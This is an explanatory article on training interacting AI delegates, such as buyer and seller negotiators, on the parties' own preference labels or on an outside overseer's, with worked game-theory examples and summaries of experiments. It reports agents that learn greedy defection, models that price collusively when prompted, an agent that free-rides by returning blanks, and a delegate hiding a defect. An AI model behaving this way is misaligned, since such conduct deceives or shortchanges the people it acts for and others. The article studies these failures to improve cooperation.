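# Training interacting AI agents on the parties' own judgments or on an outside overseer's

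## What is the choice between the parties' judgments and an overseer's?

A delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or acts for one person or organisation, its principal. Two delegates might bargain over a used van, one for the buyer and the other for the seller. To improve the pair by training, developers need someone to judge which ways of bargaining were good. The buyer and the seller could each judge by their own interests, or the judge could be an overseer, a human or AI outside the bargain who has no stake in the result.

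Their answers would differ. Suppose the buyer would pay up to £10,000 and the seller would accept anything above £8,000. A sale at £9,700 leaves the buyer £300 better off and the seller £1,700 better off. A sale at £8,500 leaves the buyer £1,500 better off and the seller £500. If shown records of both negotiations, the buyer would prefer the lower price and the seller the higher one. An overseer who adds up the two gains gets £2,000 for each sale, so has no reason to favour either price. That overseer would, however, give a lower score to a negotiation in which both delegates held out for better terms and the sale fell through. An overseer with other standards might ignore the price and check whether the seller's delegate mentioned the worn gearbox.

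Each such pick is a preference label, a recorded judgment that one of two behaviours or outcomes is better. Party labels come from the parties, meaning the people or organisations with a stake in how the interaction turns out, and overseer labels come from the judge outside it.

### From labels to trained agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure that later work on preference labels has built on. They trained one agent at a time, either a simulated robot or an Atari player, on judgments from a single source, which they called the human overseer. The overseer watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour so that the scores predicted the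 overseer's picks. The agent trained by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that raised its score. These steps ran at the same time, so the overseer kept seeing new behaviour and the new labels kept correcting the scores.

The link between picks and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives clip A the score R(A) and clip B the score R(B), then

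P(judge prefers A to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose A currently scores 2 and B scores 1. Exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the judge picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To fit the model, a program adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the sum of −ln P over all the labels, where P is the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual pick. If the judge picks A, the penalty grows by 0.31. If the judge picks B, it grows by 1.31, and the fit then moves the two scores closer together.

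The method takes little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison and between half an hour and five hours on a whole task, and they labelled less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the formula from a single judge with one set of scores to several players. Each player compares the same two records of joint play and picks one, and a separate reward for each player accounts for that player's picks. A buyer and a seller who disagree about the £9,700 sale would therefore produce two reward models, each reflecting one party's judgments.

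### Interests that partly conflict

The van sale is a general-sum game, an interaction in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The buyer and seller want different prices, but both want a sale. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the total is the same for every outcome and an overseer who adds up the gains has no reason to prefer one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that pure conflict is rare. When two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest.

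Three terms from game theory describe how such games end. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Self-interested learners can settle on one even if it is bad for all of them. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A welfare function turns the parties' separate gains into one score for the whole outcome. It can add the gains, average them, or count only the smallest. The overseer who arrived at £2,000 for the van used the simplest method, addition.

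### One game under both kinds of label

Reduce the bargain to a single choice. Each delegate can cooperate, by dealing openly, or defect, by bluffing and concealing, and the principals receive these points:

| Buyer's delegate | Seller's delegate | Buyer | Seller | Overseer's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
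| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the buyer, the seller and the overseer each label which of two outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma is better, one where both delegates cooperate and one where only the buyer's delegate defects. The buyer prefers the lone defection because it gets 5 instead of 3. The seller prefers that both cooperate because it gets 3 instead of 0. The overseer agrees with the seller because the combined payoff is 6 instead of 5. If only the seller's delegate defects instead, the buyer and seller swap answers and the overseer's stays the same.

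If the buyer's delegate is trained on the buyer's labels, and the reward model has recovered the buyer's points exactly, the delegate's average reward depends on p, the chance that the seller's delegate cooperates. Cooperating earns it 3p on average, and defecting earns it 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more for any p, so training keeps pushing the delegate towards it. The same is true for the seller's delegate. Both end up defecting, at (1,1), which Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, identifies as the game's only Nash equilibrium. Moving from there to (3,3) would be a Pareto improvement, and both principals would label (3,3) as better if asked to compare the two, but neither delegate can bring the move about by changing only its own conduct.

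If both delegates instead receive the overseer's sum as their reward, cooperating earns 6p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + p, and defecting earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Cooperating earns 3 − 2p more, which is at least 1, so both delegates settle at (3,3).

The overseer's preference for cooperation depends on the particular point values. Clifton calls a game a social dilemma when everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet each player has some reason to defect. The formal definition also requires that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the lone defector's payoff and the victim's. In this game, those totals are 6 and 5. If the lone defector's payoff rose from 5 to 7, the condition would fail, and an overseer who adds up gains would label the lone defection as better, even though it leaves one principal with nothing.

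A higher total can also leave one party worse off, even when nobody has cheated. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each car's objective matches its passenger's preferences. If each car serves only its own passenger, both take the motorway and each passenger gets 3. The highest total, 8, requires one car to take the beachfront road, which lowers its passenger's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the other's to 6. Training on the sum gives both sides more in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it leaves one passenger worse off, and that passenger's label would record the objection.

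An experiment with language models matched this arithmetic. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, renaming the moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. All the models began by scoring above the payoff for mutual defection, but when they were rewarded only for their own points, their scores fell to that level. One set of runs with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B ended at 1.0 point a round. The rewards came directly from the game, not from human labels, so the experiment is evidence about what happens when reward models are accurate, but not about whether real labels would make them accurate.

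The same team built a bargaining game in which two agents exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and neither knows at the start which of them values the coins more. Agents trained on their own rewards claimed everything, ended up with half the coins each, and averaged 27.5 a round. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to give the coins to whoever valued them more and averaged 49.9, almost the maximum. But when the researchers paired the two kinds, the agents trained on the sum fell to 17.5, while those trained on their own rewards got 50.6. Training on the sum has the same weakness in the one-round example. Against a delegate that is certain to defect, the summed reward is still 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so a delegate trained on it cooperates and its own principal gets 0.

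Repeated play makes mutual defection easier to avoid, because an agent can punish a defector in the next round. Piche and colleagues used a training method that takes account of the other player's gains, and their agents averaged 2.96 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, although some runs still collapsed into greedy play. In a single round, the payoffs alone lead agents with separate rewards to (1,1), but over many rounds the result also depends on the learning algorithm.

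### Who labels, what they label, and whose reward it becomes

Moving from the parties' labels to the overseer's sum changed who gave the labels, and it also replaced the delegates' separate rewards with one shared reward. An effect of the shared reward could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the change in judge.

If the parties remain the labellers but their scores are added together, the four outcomes again come to 6, 5, 5 and 2, and the delegates again settle at (3,3), even though there is no overseer. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure of this sort, which learns a separate reward for each party and then applies an explicitly chosen welfare function. Conversely, an overseer told to judge how well each delegate served its own principal will prefer 5 to 3 on the buyer's behalf, just as the buyer does. If each delegate is trained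 on that overseer's labels for its own side, the pair returns to (1,1).

Adding the parties' scores creates a problem that an overseer who sees the real stakes avoids. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who picks consistently gets wider gaps between scores than a person who wavers, whether or not the outcome matters more to them. If this makes the seller's points count for less than two thirds as much as the buyer's, the combined score in the prisoner's dilemma is highest when the buyer's delegate defects alone, rather than when both delegates cooperate.

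A separate choice is whether to judge one agent's conduct or the joint outcome. An overseer who reads the whole van negotiation can mark down the seller's delegate for hiding the gearbox problem without penalizing the buyer's delegate, but one who learns only that the van sold for £9,700 cannot tell how either delegate behaved. The parties have the same choice, since a buyer can grade the price or how hard the delegate bargained for it.

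Engineers already have some experience with choosing between individual rewards and a shared one, mostly in teams of agents that work for a single user. Much of the older research treats a team reward as a weak signal for any one agent and adds an estimate of what each contributed. The need for that estimate is now less clear. In a comparison that *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites, agents that learned from the team reward alone matched more elaborate methods on the same tests in the video game StarCraft. *Avalon-M1* itself trains all its language-model agents on a single collective reward, with no individual credit. When all the agents work for one user, nobody loses if one agent gets credit for another's work. But when agents represent a buyer and a seller, a shared reward trains each agent partly on gains that its own principal never receives.

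### Where the question comes from

Research on training AI systems from human judgments long focused on one person and one system. Three research agendas published in 2020 covered settings with many people and many systems.

Clifton's came first, in January, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent large-scale suffering caused by AI. It dealt with failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, including destructive conflict and coercion. One section covered systems that keep a human in the loop, and how these human-machine pairs would behave towards one another. The human in each pair is either the user of an AI tool or an overseer whose preferences an agent tries to follow.

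In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in June 2020, Critch and Krueger classified delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved, from one person with one system up to several people with several systems. They argued that the simplest case would soon give way to more complex ones. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its creators may disagree about its use, and people can make money by selling copies or building rival systems. As an example of what can follow, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of trading algorithms that competing firms were running against each other. They also considered the optimistic view that people might manage without special technical preparation, since they have coordinated on new technology before, as with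 the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals.

In December, Dafoe and colleagues drew two distinctions that closely match the choice of labels. The first was between the individual perspective, which aims to advance one participant's goals among others, and the planner's perspective, which aims at the welfare of the whole population. Rewarding agents separately on the parties' labels fits the individual perspective, and rewarding them on an overseer's sum fits the planner's. The second was between the "vertical" relation of a person to that person's AI system and the "horizontal" relation among several principals. They wrote that work on alignment, which concerns the vertical relation, had paid too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment.

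An overseer does not solve the horizontal problem if each side brings its own. In a later overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk described games in which players can cooperate in several ways but disagree about which is best, such as two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Agents that learned to cooperate in separate training runs, as agents from different developers would, often aimed at different outcomes when they met and ended up with a result worse for both. Similarly, if the buyer's and seller's developers each hire an impartial judge and the judges disagree about a fair price, the van may still go unsold.

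Sourbut and colleagues defined the vertical and horizontal problems mathematically. They distinguish failures of control, in which an agent does not act as its principal would wish, from failures of cooperation, in which agents that do act as their principals would wish still work badly together. They prove that eliminating failures of control does not eliminate failures of cooperation. Some games have a single Nash equilibrium in which the principals lose almost everything they could have had, even though every agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and pursues them with perfect competence. Conitzer (2024) gave a similar example in a talk, *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, with two agents whose aims each match humanity's almost exactly and whose only equilibrium is terrible for everyone. Conitzer also asked which people get to give the feedback that trains AI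 systems, and how developers should combine their answers when they disagree.

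## What happens when each agent is trained on its own principal's preferences?

The most direct way to train delegates on party labels is to fit one reward model to each party's labels and then look for a Nash equilibrium among the delegates. Zhang and colleagues were the first to work out what this requires. They study a game with a fixed number of steps. At each step, all players see the current state and act simultaneously, and their combined actions determine what happens next. Each player also earns a reward at each step and tries to maximize its total. These rewards can differ between players, and the training algorithm has no access to them. The algorithm also works offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of past records and cannot try new moves.

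The records, called trajectories, come in pairs. Each trajectory lists the states and all the players' actions from the first step to the last. Each player labels every pair 1 if it prefers the first trajectory and −1 if it prefers the second. If the buyer prefers the first of two van negotiations and the seller prefers the second, the labels are (1, −1). The algorithm uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a separate reward to each player's labels, with a trajectory's score being the player's total reward over it.

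When each agent is trained on its own reward, nobody has to decide how many of the buyer's points equal one of the seller's, as they would if the rewards were added together. Doubling all the seller's scores wouldn't change the seller's best reply to any strategy, so the game's equilibria would stay the same.

The Nash gap measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. For each player, take the most it could earn by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs, and subtract what it earns now. Then add up the differences:

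Nash gap(π) = Σ_i [ max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π) ].

Here π is the full set of strategies, π_−i is everyone's strategy except player i's, and V_i is player i's expected total reward. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection has a gap of 0. If only the buyer's delegate defects, the gap is 1, because the seller's delegate could gain 1 by defecting too. Mutual cooperation has a gap of 4, because each delegate could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An algorithm that minimises the Nash gap therefore ranks mutual cooperation last, even though it has the highest total payoff.

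### Which records the parties must label

When a single agent learns from a fixed dataset, records of good behaviour are enough, because a cautious algorithm can find the best strategy if the records cover it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this does not hold for several players, using two small games that an algorithm cannot tell apart. In both games, the second player wants to minimise the first player's reward.

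| First player | Second player | First player's reward, game A | First player's reward, game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| up | right | 1 | 0 |
| down | left | 0 | 1 |
| down | right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium of game A is up and left, and the equilibrium of game B is down and right. Suppose the dataset contains only those two outcomes. Both have a value of 0.5 in both games, so neither player has a reason to prefer one to the other, and each label is equally likely to favor either outcome in both games. More labels would therefore not help the algorithm tell the games apart. Whatever strategies it picks, their Nash gaps in the two games add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in at least one game.

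The dataset lacks records of one player deviating while the other stays put. In game A, a record of down and left would show the first player falling from 0.5 to 0, and a record of up and right would show the second player also doing worse. If both records were labeled, the algorithm could confirm that up and left is an equilibrium without seeing down and right.

This holds generally if each reward is a linear function of known features of the state and actions. If the data cover an equilibrium and every one-sided deviation from it, a condition called unilateral coverage, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium. For each candidate set of strategies, it estimates the most each player could plausibly get by deviating and the least they could plausibly get by staying. It then chooses the candidate with the smallest total difference. Where data are scarce, the plausible range is wide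 and the difference is large, so the algorithm tends to avoid strategies with little data behind them.

Unilateral coverage requires far fewer combinations of actions than full coverage. If five delegates each choose once from ten actions, there are 100,000 possible combinations, but an equilibrium and its one-sided deviations make up only 46 of them. However, nobody knows in advance which 46. Deviating from an equilibrium also brings the deviator no gain, so competent delegates seldom do it, and logs of ordinary negotiations will contain few examples. Someone would have to make the seller's delegate try poor offers on purpose, do the same separately with the buyer's, and then ask both parties to compare the results with normal play.

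Bad labels make the task harder. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker has arbitrarily altered a fraction ε of the dataset. Their bound on the Nash gap grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover every strategy, but with √ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and its one-sided deviations. When 1 per cent of the records are corrupted, √ε is 10 per cent, so corruption weakens the guarantee more when the data cover fewer strategies. Both bounds rise with the number of players.

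Even with clean labels, finding a Nash equilibrium in a large general-sum game can take an impractical amount of computation. Nika and colleagues therefore also offer a faster algorithm that targets a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players follow a joint plan, which may use a shared random signal, and no player gains by opting out before learning its part.

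### Experiments with teams

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the algorithm in their proof, which is too slow to run, with a simpler one. No people took part. A program generated the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the agents' true scores. The researchers varied the mix of records, which came from fully trained "experts", half-trained "rookies", agents that moved at random, and groups of experts with one rookie among them, to represent one-sided deviation. The experiments included Overcooked, in which two agents cook and serve dishes in a small kitchen, and Reference, in which each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other can identify.

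| Records in the dataset | Overcooked score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| equal parts expert, one-rookie, all-rookie and random | 238.89 | −18.89 |
| half expert, a quarter one-rookie, a quarter random | 221.80 | −18.80 |
| three quarters expert, a quarter random | 35.26 | −18.80 |
| all expert | 3.36 | −28.97 |

Training on expert play alone gave the worst results in Overcooked and Reference. In Overcooked, adding the one-rookie records raised the average score from 35 to 222, as the theory would suggest, though scores varied widely between runs. In Reference, adding random play helped just as much as adding one-rookie play. The mix made almost no difference in a third game, Spread, and in a fourth, Tag, the quality of the expert play mattered more than variety.

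We can learn little from these results about conflicting labels, because the agents were all on the same side. The learning method, a value decomposition network, adds the agents' separate values into a team value, and the two alternatives the researchers tried also scored the agents collectively. Tag normally sets three predators against a prey, but the researchers froze the prey's behaviour and trained only the predators. If a buyer's and a seller's delegates learned this way, they would maximise the sum of the two fitted rewards rather than look for a Nash equilibrium between them.

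In the experiments, the method also depended heavily on staying close to recorded behaviour. When the researchers removed a penalty for departing from it, the Overcooked score fell to zero even with the most varied dataset. Larger groups caused problems too, and with seven agents in Spread, the trained agents did worse than agents moving at random.

### Several equilibria and no way to choose

Even if the labels are accurate, the records are complete and the Nash gap is zero, the principals may be worse off than they need to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium gives each of them 1, although both could get 3. Another problem is that the principals may disagree about which equilibrium is best when a game has several.

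The standard example is Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In this version, the first friend strongly prefers Bach.

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| both choose Bach | 4 | 1 |
| both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| different concerts | 0 | 0 |

Meeting at Bach and meeting at Stravinsky are both Nash equilibria, since anyone who switches alone gets 0. In a third equilibrium, the first person picks Bach two thirds of the time and the second person picks it one third of the time. The first person then averages 4/3 from either choice (4 × 1/3 from Bach and 2 × 2/3 from Stravinsky), and the second averages 2/3 from either choice, so neither has a reason to change. They go to different concerts five times in nine, and both do worse than if they had agreed on either composer. All three equilibria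 have a Nash gap of zero, so an algorithm can't use the gap to choose between them.

A welfare function could break the tie, but reasonable welfare functions disagree. The sum of the payoffs is higher at Bach (5 against 4), but the worse-off person gets more at Stravinsky (2 against 1). The product of the payoffs is 4 at both concerts. By that measure, a coin toss that both people can see is better than either concert, because it gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. If the game were symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, the coin toss would give each person an average of 2.5, and every impartial rule would accept it.

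*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when different principals train their agents separately for games like this, using two learning methods that had produced cooperation before. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes account of how its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. In the second method, a kind of tit-for-tat, the agent learns one strategy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment strategy that it switches to when the other side stops cooperating. The paper compares self-play, between agents from the same training run, with cross-play, between agents from different runs.

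In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from different runs still cooperated. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents settled on Bach in some runs and Stravinsky in others, and agents that had settled on different composers failed to meet when paired. Each agent had learned its convention with its training partner, and no one had told it which composer to favour.

The clearest figures come from a game in which players collect coins on a grid. They must pick up some coins together, which gives the highest total but favours one player, and others alone. A score of 1 is the best result under one of the welfare functions in the experiment, and 0 means cooperation failed. Two tit-for-tat agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that penalised inequality scored 0.95. When the first player's agent maximised the total and the second player's penalised inequality, the score was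 0.12.

Both agents in that last pair were trying to cooperate. Under the inequality rule, the player who gains less from the shared coins may sometimes take one alone. An agent that maximises the total can mistake this for cheating and punish it. When the two players swapped rules, the score was 0.92, probably because the player who gains less then had a rule that gave it no reason to take extra coins.

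Stastny and colleagues also tried giving agents a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the other agent seemed to be following a different function from the list, the agent drew again from the list before punishing it. When the first player's agent could accept either welfare function and the second player's agent accepted only its own, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91. But the flexible agent ends up adopting the inflexible agent's welfare function, so each principal has a reason to send an inflexible one. The agents in these experiments also knew each other's rewards, which agents for real buyers and sellers usually would not. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where several of the researchers worked, has suggested that AI developers coordinate in advance on the standards their agents will use in bargaining.

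Conversation can help separately trained agents coordinate. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several classic games, including Bach or Stravinsky under its older name, Battle of the Sexes. Models from separate training runs could exchange two rounds of messages before choosing, and they still reached the equilibria they were trained to reach.

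The exception was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The players discussed the problem sensibly but often failed to do what they had discussed. They reliably settled on an equilibrium only after another fine-tuned model, acting as a rule designer, added short instructions to their prompts. All the training runs shared the same objective, so this was an easier test than that of Stastny and colleagues, who paired agents with different welfare functions.

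### Language models rewarded for their own points

An experiment by Huh and Mohapatra isolates the effect of training on one principal's payoff. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player A wins if the choices match, and Player B wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal chances, and their payoffs average zero. When the researchers fine-tuned both players, their payoffs were roughly equal. When they fine-tuned only Player A to maximise its own payoff, against a fixed copy of the original model, Player A did much better than Player B. Nobody can gain an advantage over an opponent who chooses at random with equal chances, so Player A must have found a pattern in Player B's choices. A principal who can afford to train a delegate may therefore gain at the expense of one who uses a model without further training.

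In games where both sides could gain, training each agent on its own points usually leaves both with less. Piche and colleagues found this in the prisoner's dilemma, a coin-splitting game, and a third game in which two agents divide hats, books and balls and each can see what every item is worth to the other. The result held for models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the third game, the agents learned to bid the maximum for everything, including items that the other agent valued ten times as much. In the coin-splitting game, training made the agents' proposals greedier but didn't make the agents less honest. Those that claimed every coin had first told each other the truth about who valued the coins more.

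An equilibrium that is bad for the players can be good for people outside the game. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices calculated from economic theory. One version maximised its own payoff. The other balanced its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models then set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the Nash equilibrium price, the moral version charged well below it, and the original GPT-4o charged somewhat above it. When the prompt encouraged collusion, all three charged more than the equilibrium price, and the original model came close to what a monopolist would charge. Training each agent to pursue its own profit therefore gave the firms' customers lower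 prices than the unmodified model did.

### Training changes that restored cooperation

The method with which Piche and colleagues restored cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its advantage, which is how much better the agent's later points turned out than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

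credit to agent 1 in round t = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k).

A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives less weight to rounds further in the past. For the prisoner's dilemma, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Suppose agent 1 is in the second round and considers a move with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for the other agent. If the first round went well for agent 1, with an advantage of 2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2), or 2.43. Adding agent 1's own −1 gives a total credit of 1.43, so training encourages the generous move. If the first round went badly, with an advantage of −2, the total is −3.43 and training discourages the move. The agent learns to be generous when earlier rounds have gone well for it and to stop when they have not, which resembles tit-for-tat.

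In the game with hats, books and balls, the average score rose from 82.5 for greedy agents to 109.8, about 86 per cent of the maximum. When the researchers removed the added term, every run became greedy again. The method is fragile. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to repeat the coin-splitting result with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. The method also needs the other agent's advantages, but only during training. To use it on party labels, the buyer's developer would also need a reward model for the seller, which requires the seller's labels or a good guess at them.

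Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without that information. Their agents were small neural networks, far simpler than language models, which played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and learned only from their own rewards. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents that followed randomly drawn fixed rules. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they were facing. They learned to cooperate in this setup, but defected if they trained only against each other or if the researchers told them whom they were facing.

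The researchers explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately. An agent that meets many kinds of opponent learns to identify its opponent during a game and adapt. An opponent can then extort it by inducing it to keep cooperating on unfair terms, and a second agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to do this. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation and both ended up cooperating. Variety among opponents seems to matter. Piche and colleagues also had their agents play older versions of themselves, but without the added term this did not prevent greed, perhaps because past copies of one agent differ less from each other than random strategies do. Nobody has yet shown that the approach of Weis and colleagues works for language models that bargain in words.

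*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to change a game's rules so that selfish agents cooperate, objects that cooperative training works only if well-meaning users or developers choose to apply it. Piche and colleagues' results for the coin-splitting game allow a rough estimate of whether a self-interested principal would do so.

| First delegate's training | Second delegate's training | First delegate's points | Second delegate's points |
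|---|---|---|---|
| own points | own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Against a greedy delegate, a principal who chooses Advantage Alignment gets 26.2, which is 1.3 less than the 27.5 from choosing a greedy delegate. Against a delegate trained with Advantage Alignment, the same choice brings 41.6 instead of 30.0, a gain of 11.6. On these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice once more than about one in ten of the delegates that a principal's delegate will meet are also trained with it. Below that share, each principal does slightly better with a greedy delegate, so if all of them choose one, none gains by being the first to switch.

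## What happens when one overseer's judgment trains all the agents?

Suppose an overseer reads two records of the van negotiation and prefers the first. If that preference covers the whole negotiation, developers fit one reward model and train both delegates on its score. If the overseer judges each delegate's performance separately, developers can fit two reward models and train each delegate on the score from its own model.

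With a shared score, neither delegate can gain at the other's expense, and the joint behaviour that scores highest is always a Nash equilibrium, but there can be worse equilibria too. Suppose the overseer gives 6 points if both delegates put their terms in writing, 2 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If both have learned to put nothing in writing, they will stay that way, because either one changing alone would lower the score from 2 to 0.

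When the overseer scores each delegate separately, the incentives depend on what the overseer looks for. If it scores only how well each delegate served its principal, the delegates face the prisoner's dilemma again. The overseer can make cooperation the better choice by also deducting more than 2 points for bluffing, because defecting never gains a delegate more than 2 points in that game.

### Which agent earned the score

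Suppose an overseer gives a negotiation over a van 8 out of 10, when similar negotiations average 6. Training on that shared score makes everything both delegates did more likely, including the seller's delegate keeping quiet about the gearbox. Over many negotiations, training should favor the useful moves, because they appear more often in high-scoring negotiations. But with more agents and longer conversations, each agent's score depends more on what the others did, so learning takes longer.

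*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of language-model agents in which one almost stopped contributing. The first agent planned how to solve a maths problem and the second carried out the steps. Every turn received the same credit, based only on the final answer. As training went on, the second agent often returned blanks or repeated the planner's words. The pair scored 75.0 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, before training and 74.4 after. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6.

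The shared verdict was only part of the cause. The training method also divided each conversation's credit by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn gets half the credit in the first and a quarter in the second. Conversations in which one agent contributes nothing tend to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

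*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates an agent's contribution by comparing the team's result with the result when that agent is absent. If two agents together solve eight problems in ten and the first alone solves seven, the second gets credit for one. But if either agent could have done the job alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Each of the two agents then gets half the credit. However, the calculation requires a result for every possible group of agents, and ten agents can form 1,024 groups, while twenty can form more than a million. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes the calculation as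 impractical for the large teams that industry uses, even when sampling is used to approximate it.

The benefit of finer credit varies. The counterfactual method often helped on maths problems, but its gains differed between models and datasets. In *COSAC* (2026), four small language models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, training with individual credit led to a final score of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a method without it. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the simpler method scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

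These agents all worked for the same side. In a negotiation, developers can't remove the seller's delegate and see what remains of the sale, so they would have to replace it with a standard delegate and compare the results. That comparison would still measure what the delegate added to the joint outcome, which may be quite different from what it won for the seller.

### Separate labels for each agent

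An overseer can also assign credit directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes a method in which a language model reads the whole interaction and assesses each agent's contribution in writing.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own judge, called a teacher. The teacher compares two short records and picks the one in which its agent did better, taking into account the agent's role and its help to the others. A separate reward model learns from each teacher's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The training program then adds the models' scores into a single reward that all the agents share.

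The team tested this method, MAGPIE, on four tasks. In the first, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the second, a speaker that cannot move directs a listener to the right landmark. In the third, two agents with partial information must each reach a target. The fourth is a simulated phone factory, where three agents set the speeds of circuit-board production, assembly and testing, and must finish phones without wasting energy or overfilling the next stage's queue. In all four tasks, MAGPIE came close to the results of agents trained on the true reward, though it fell slightly short in the first.

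On the first and fourth tasks, MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from labels for the whole team. The paper shows only learning curves for this comparison, not final scores, and the set-up favoured MAGPIE. Simple rules generated all the labels, and whenever the teachers disagreed about a pair of records, the team-level methods received a random label, meant to imitate a person with too much to watch. If three teachers' picks were unrelated, they would all agree only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the team labels would be random. A real overseer might weigh the disagreement and choose sensibly.

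MAGPIE's guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium also assumes that the agents' interests never seriously conflict. In the proof, a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change helps the team, and one agent's gain always outweighs any harm to the others. A buyer in the prisoner's dilemma could not be such a teacher, because when the buyer's delegate abandons mutual cooperation, the buyer gains 2 points and the seller loses 3. MAGPIE's teachers therefore resemble one overseer who has divided up the work, and its results are weak evidence about labels from opposing parties.

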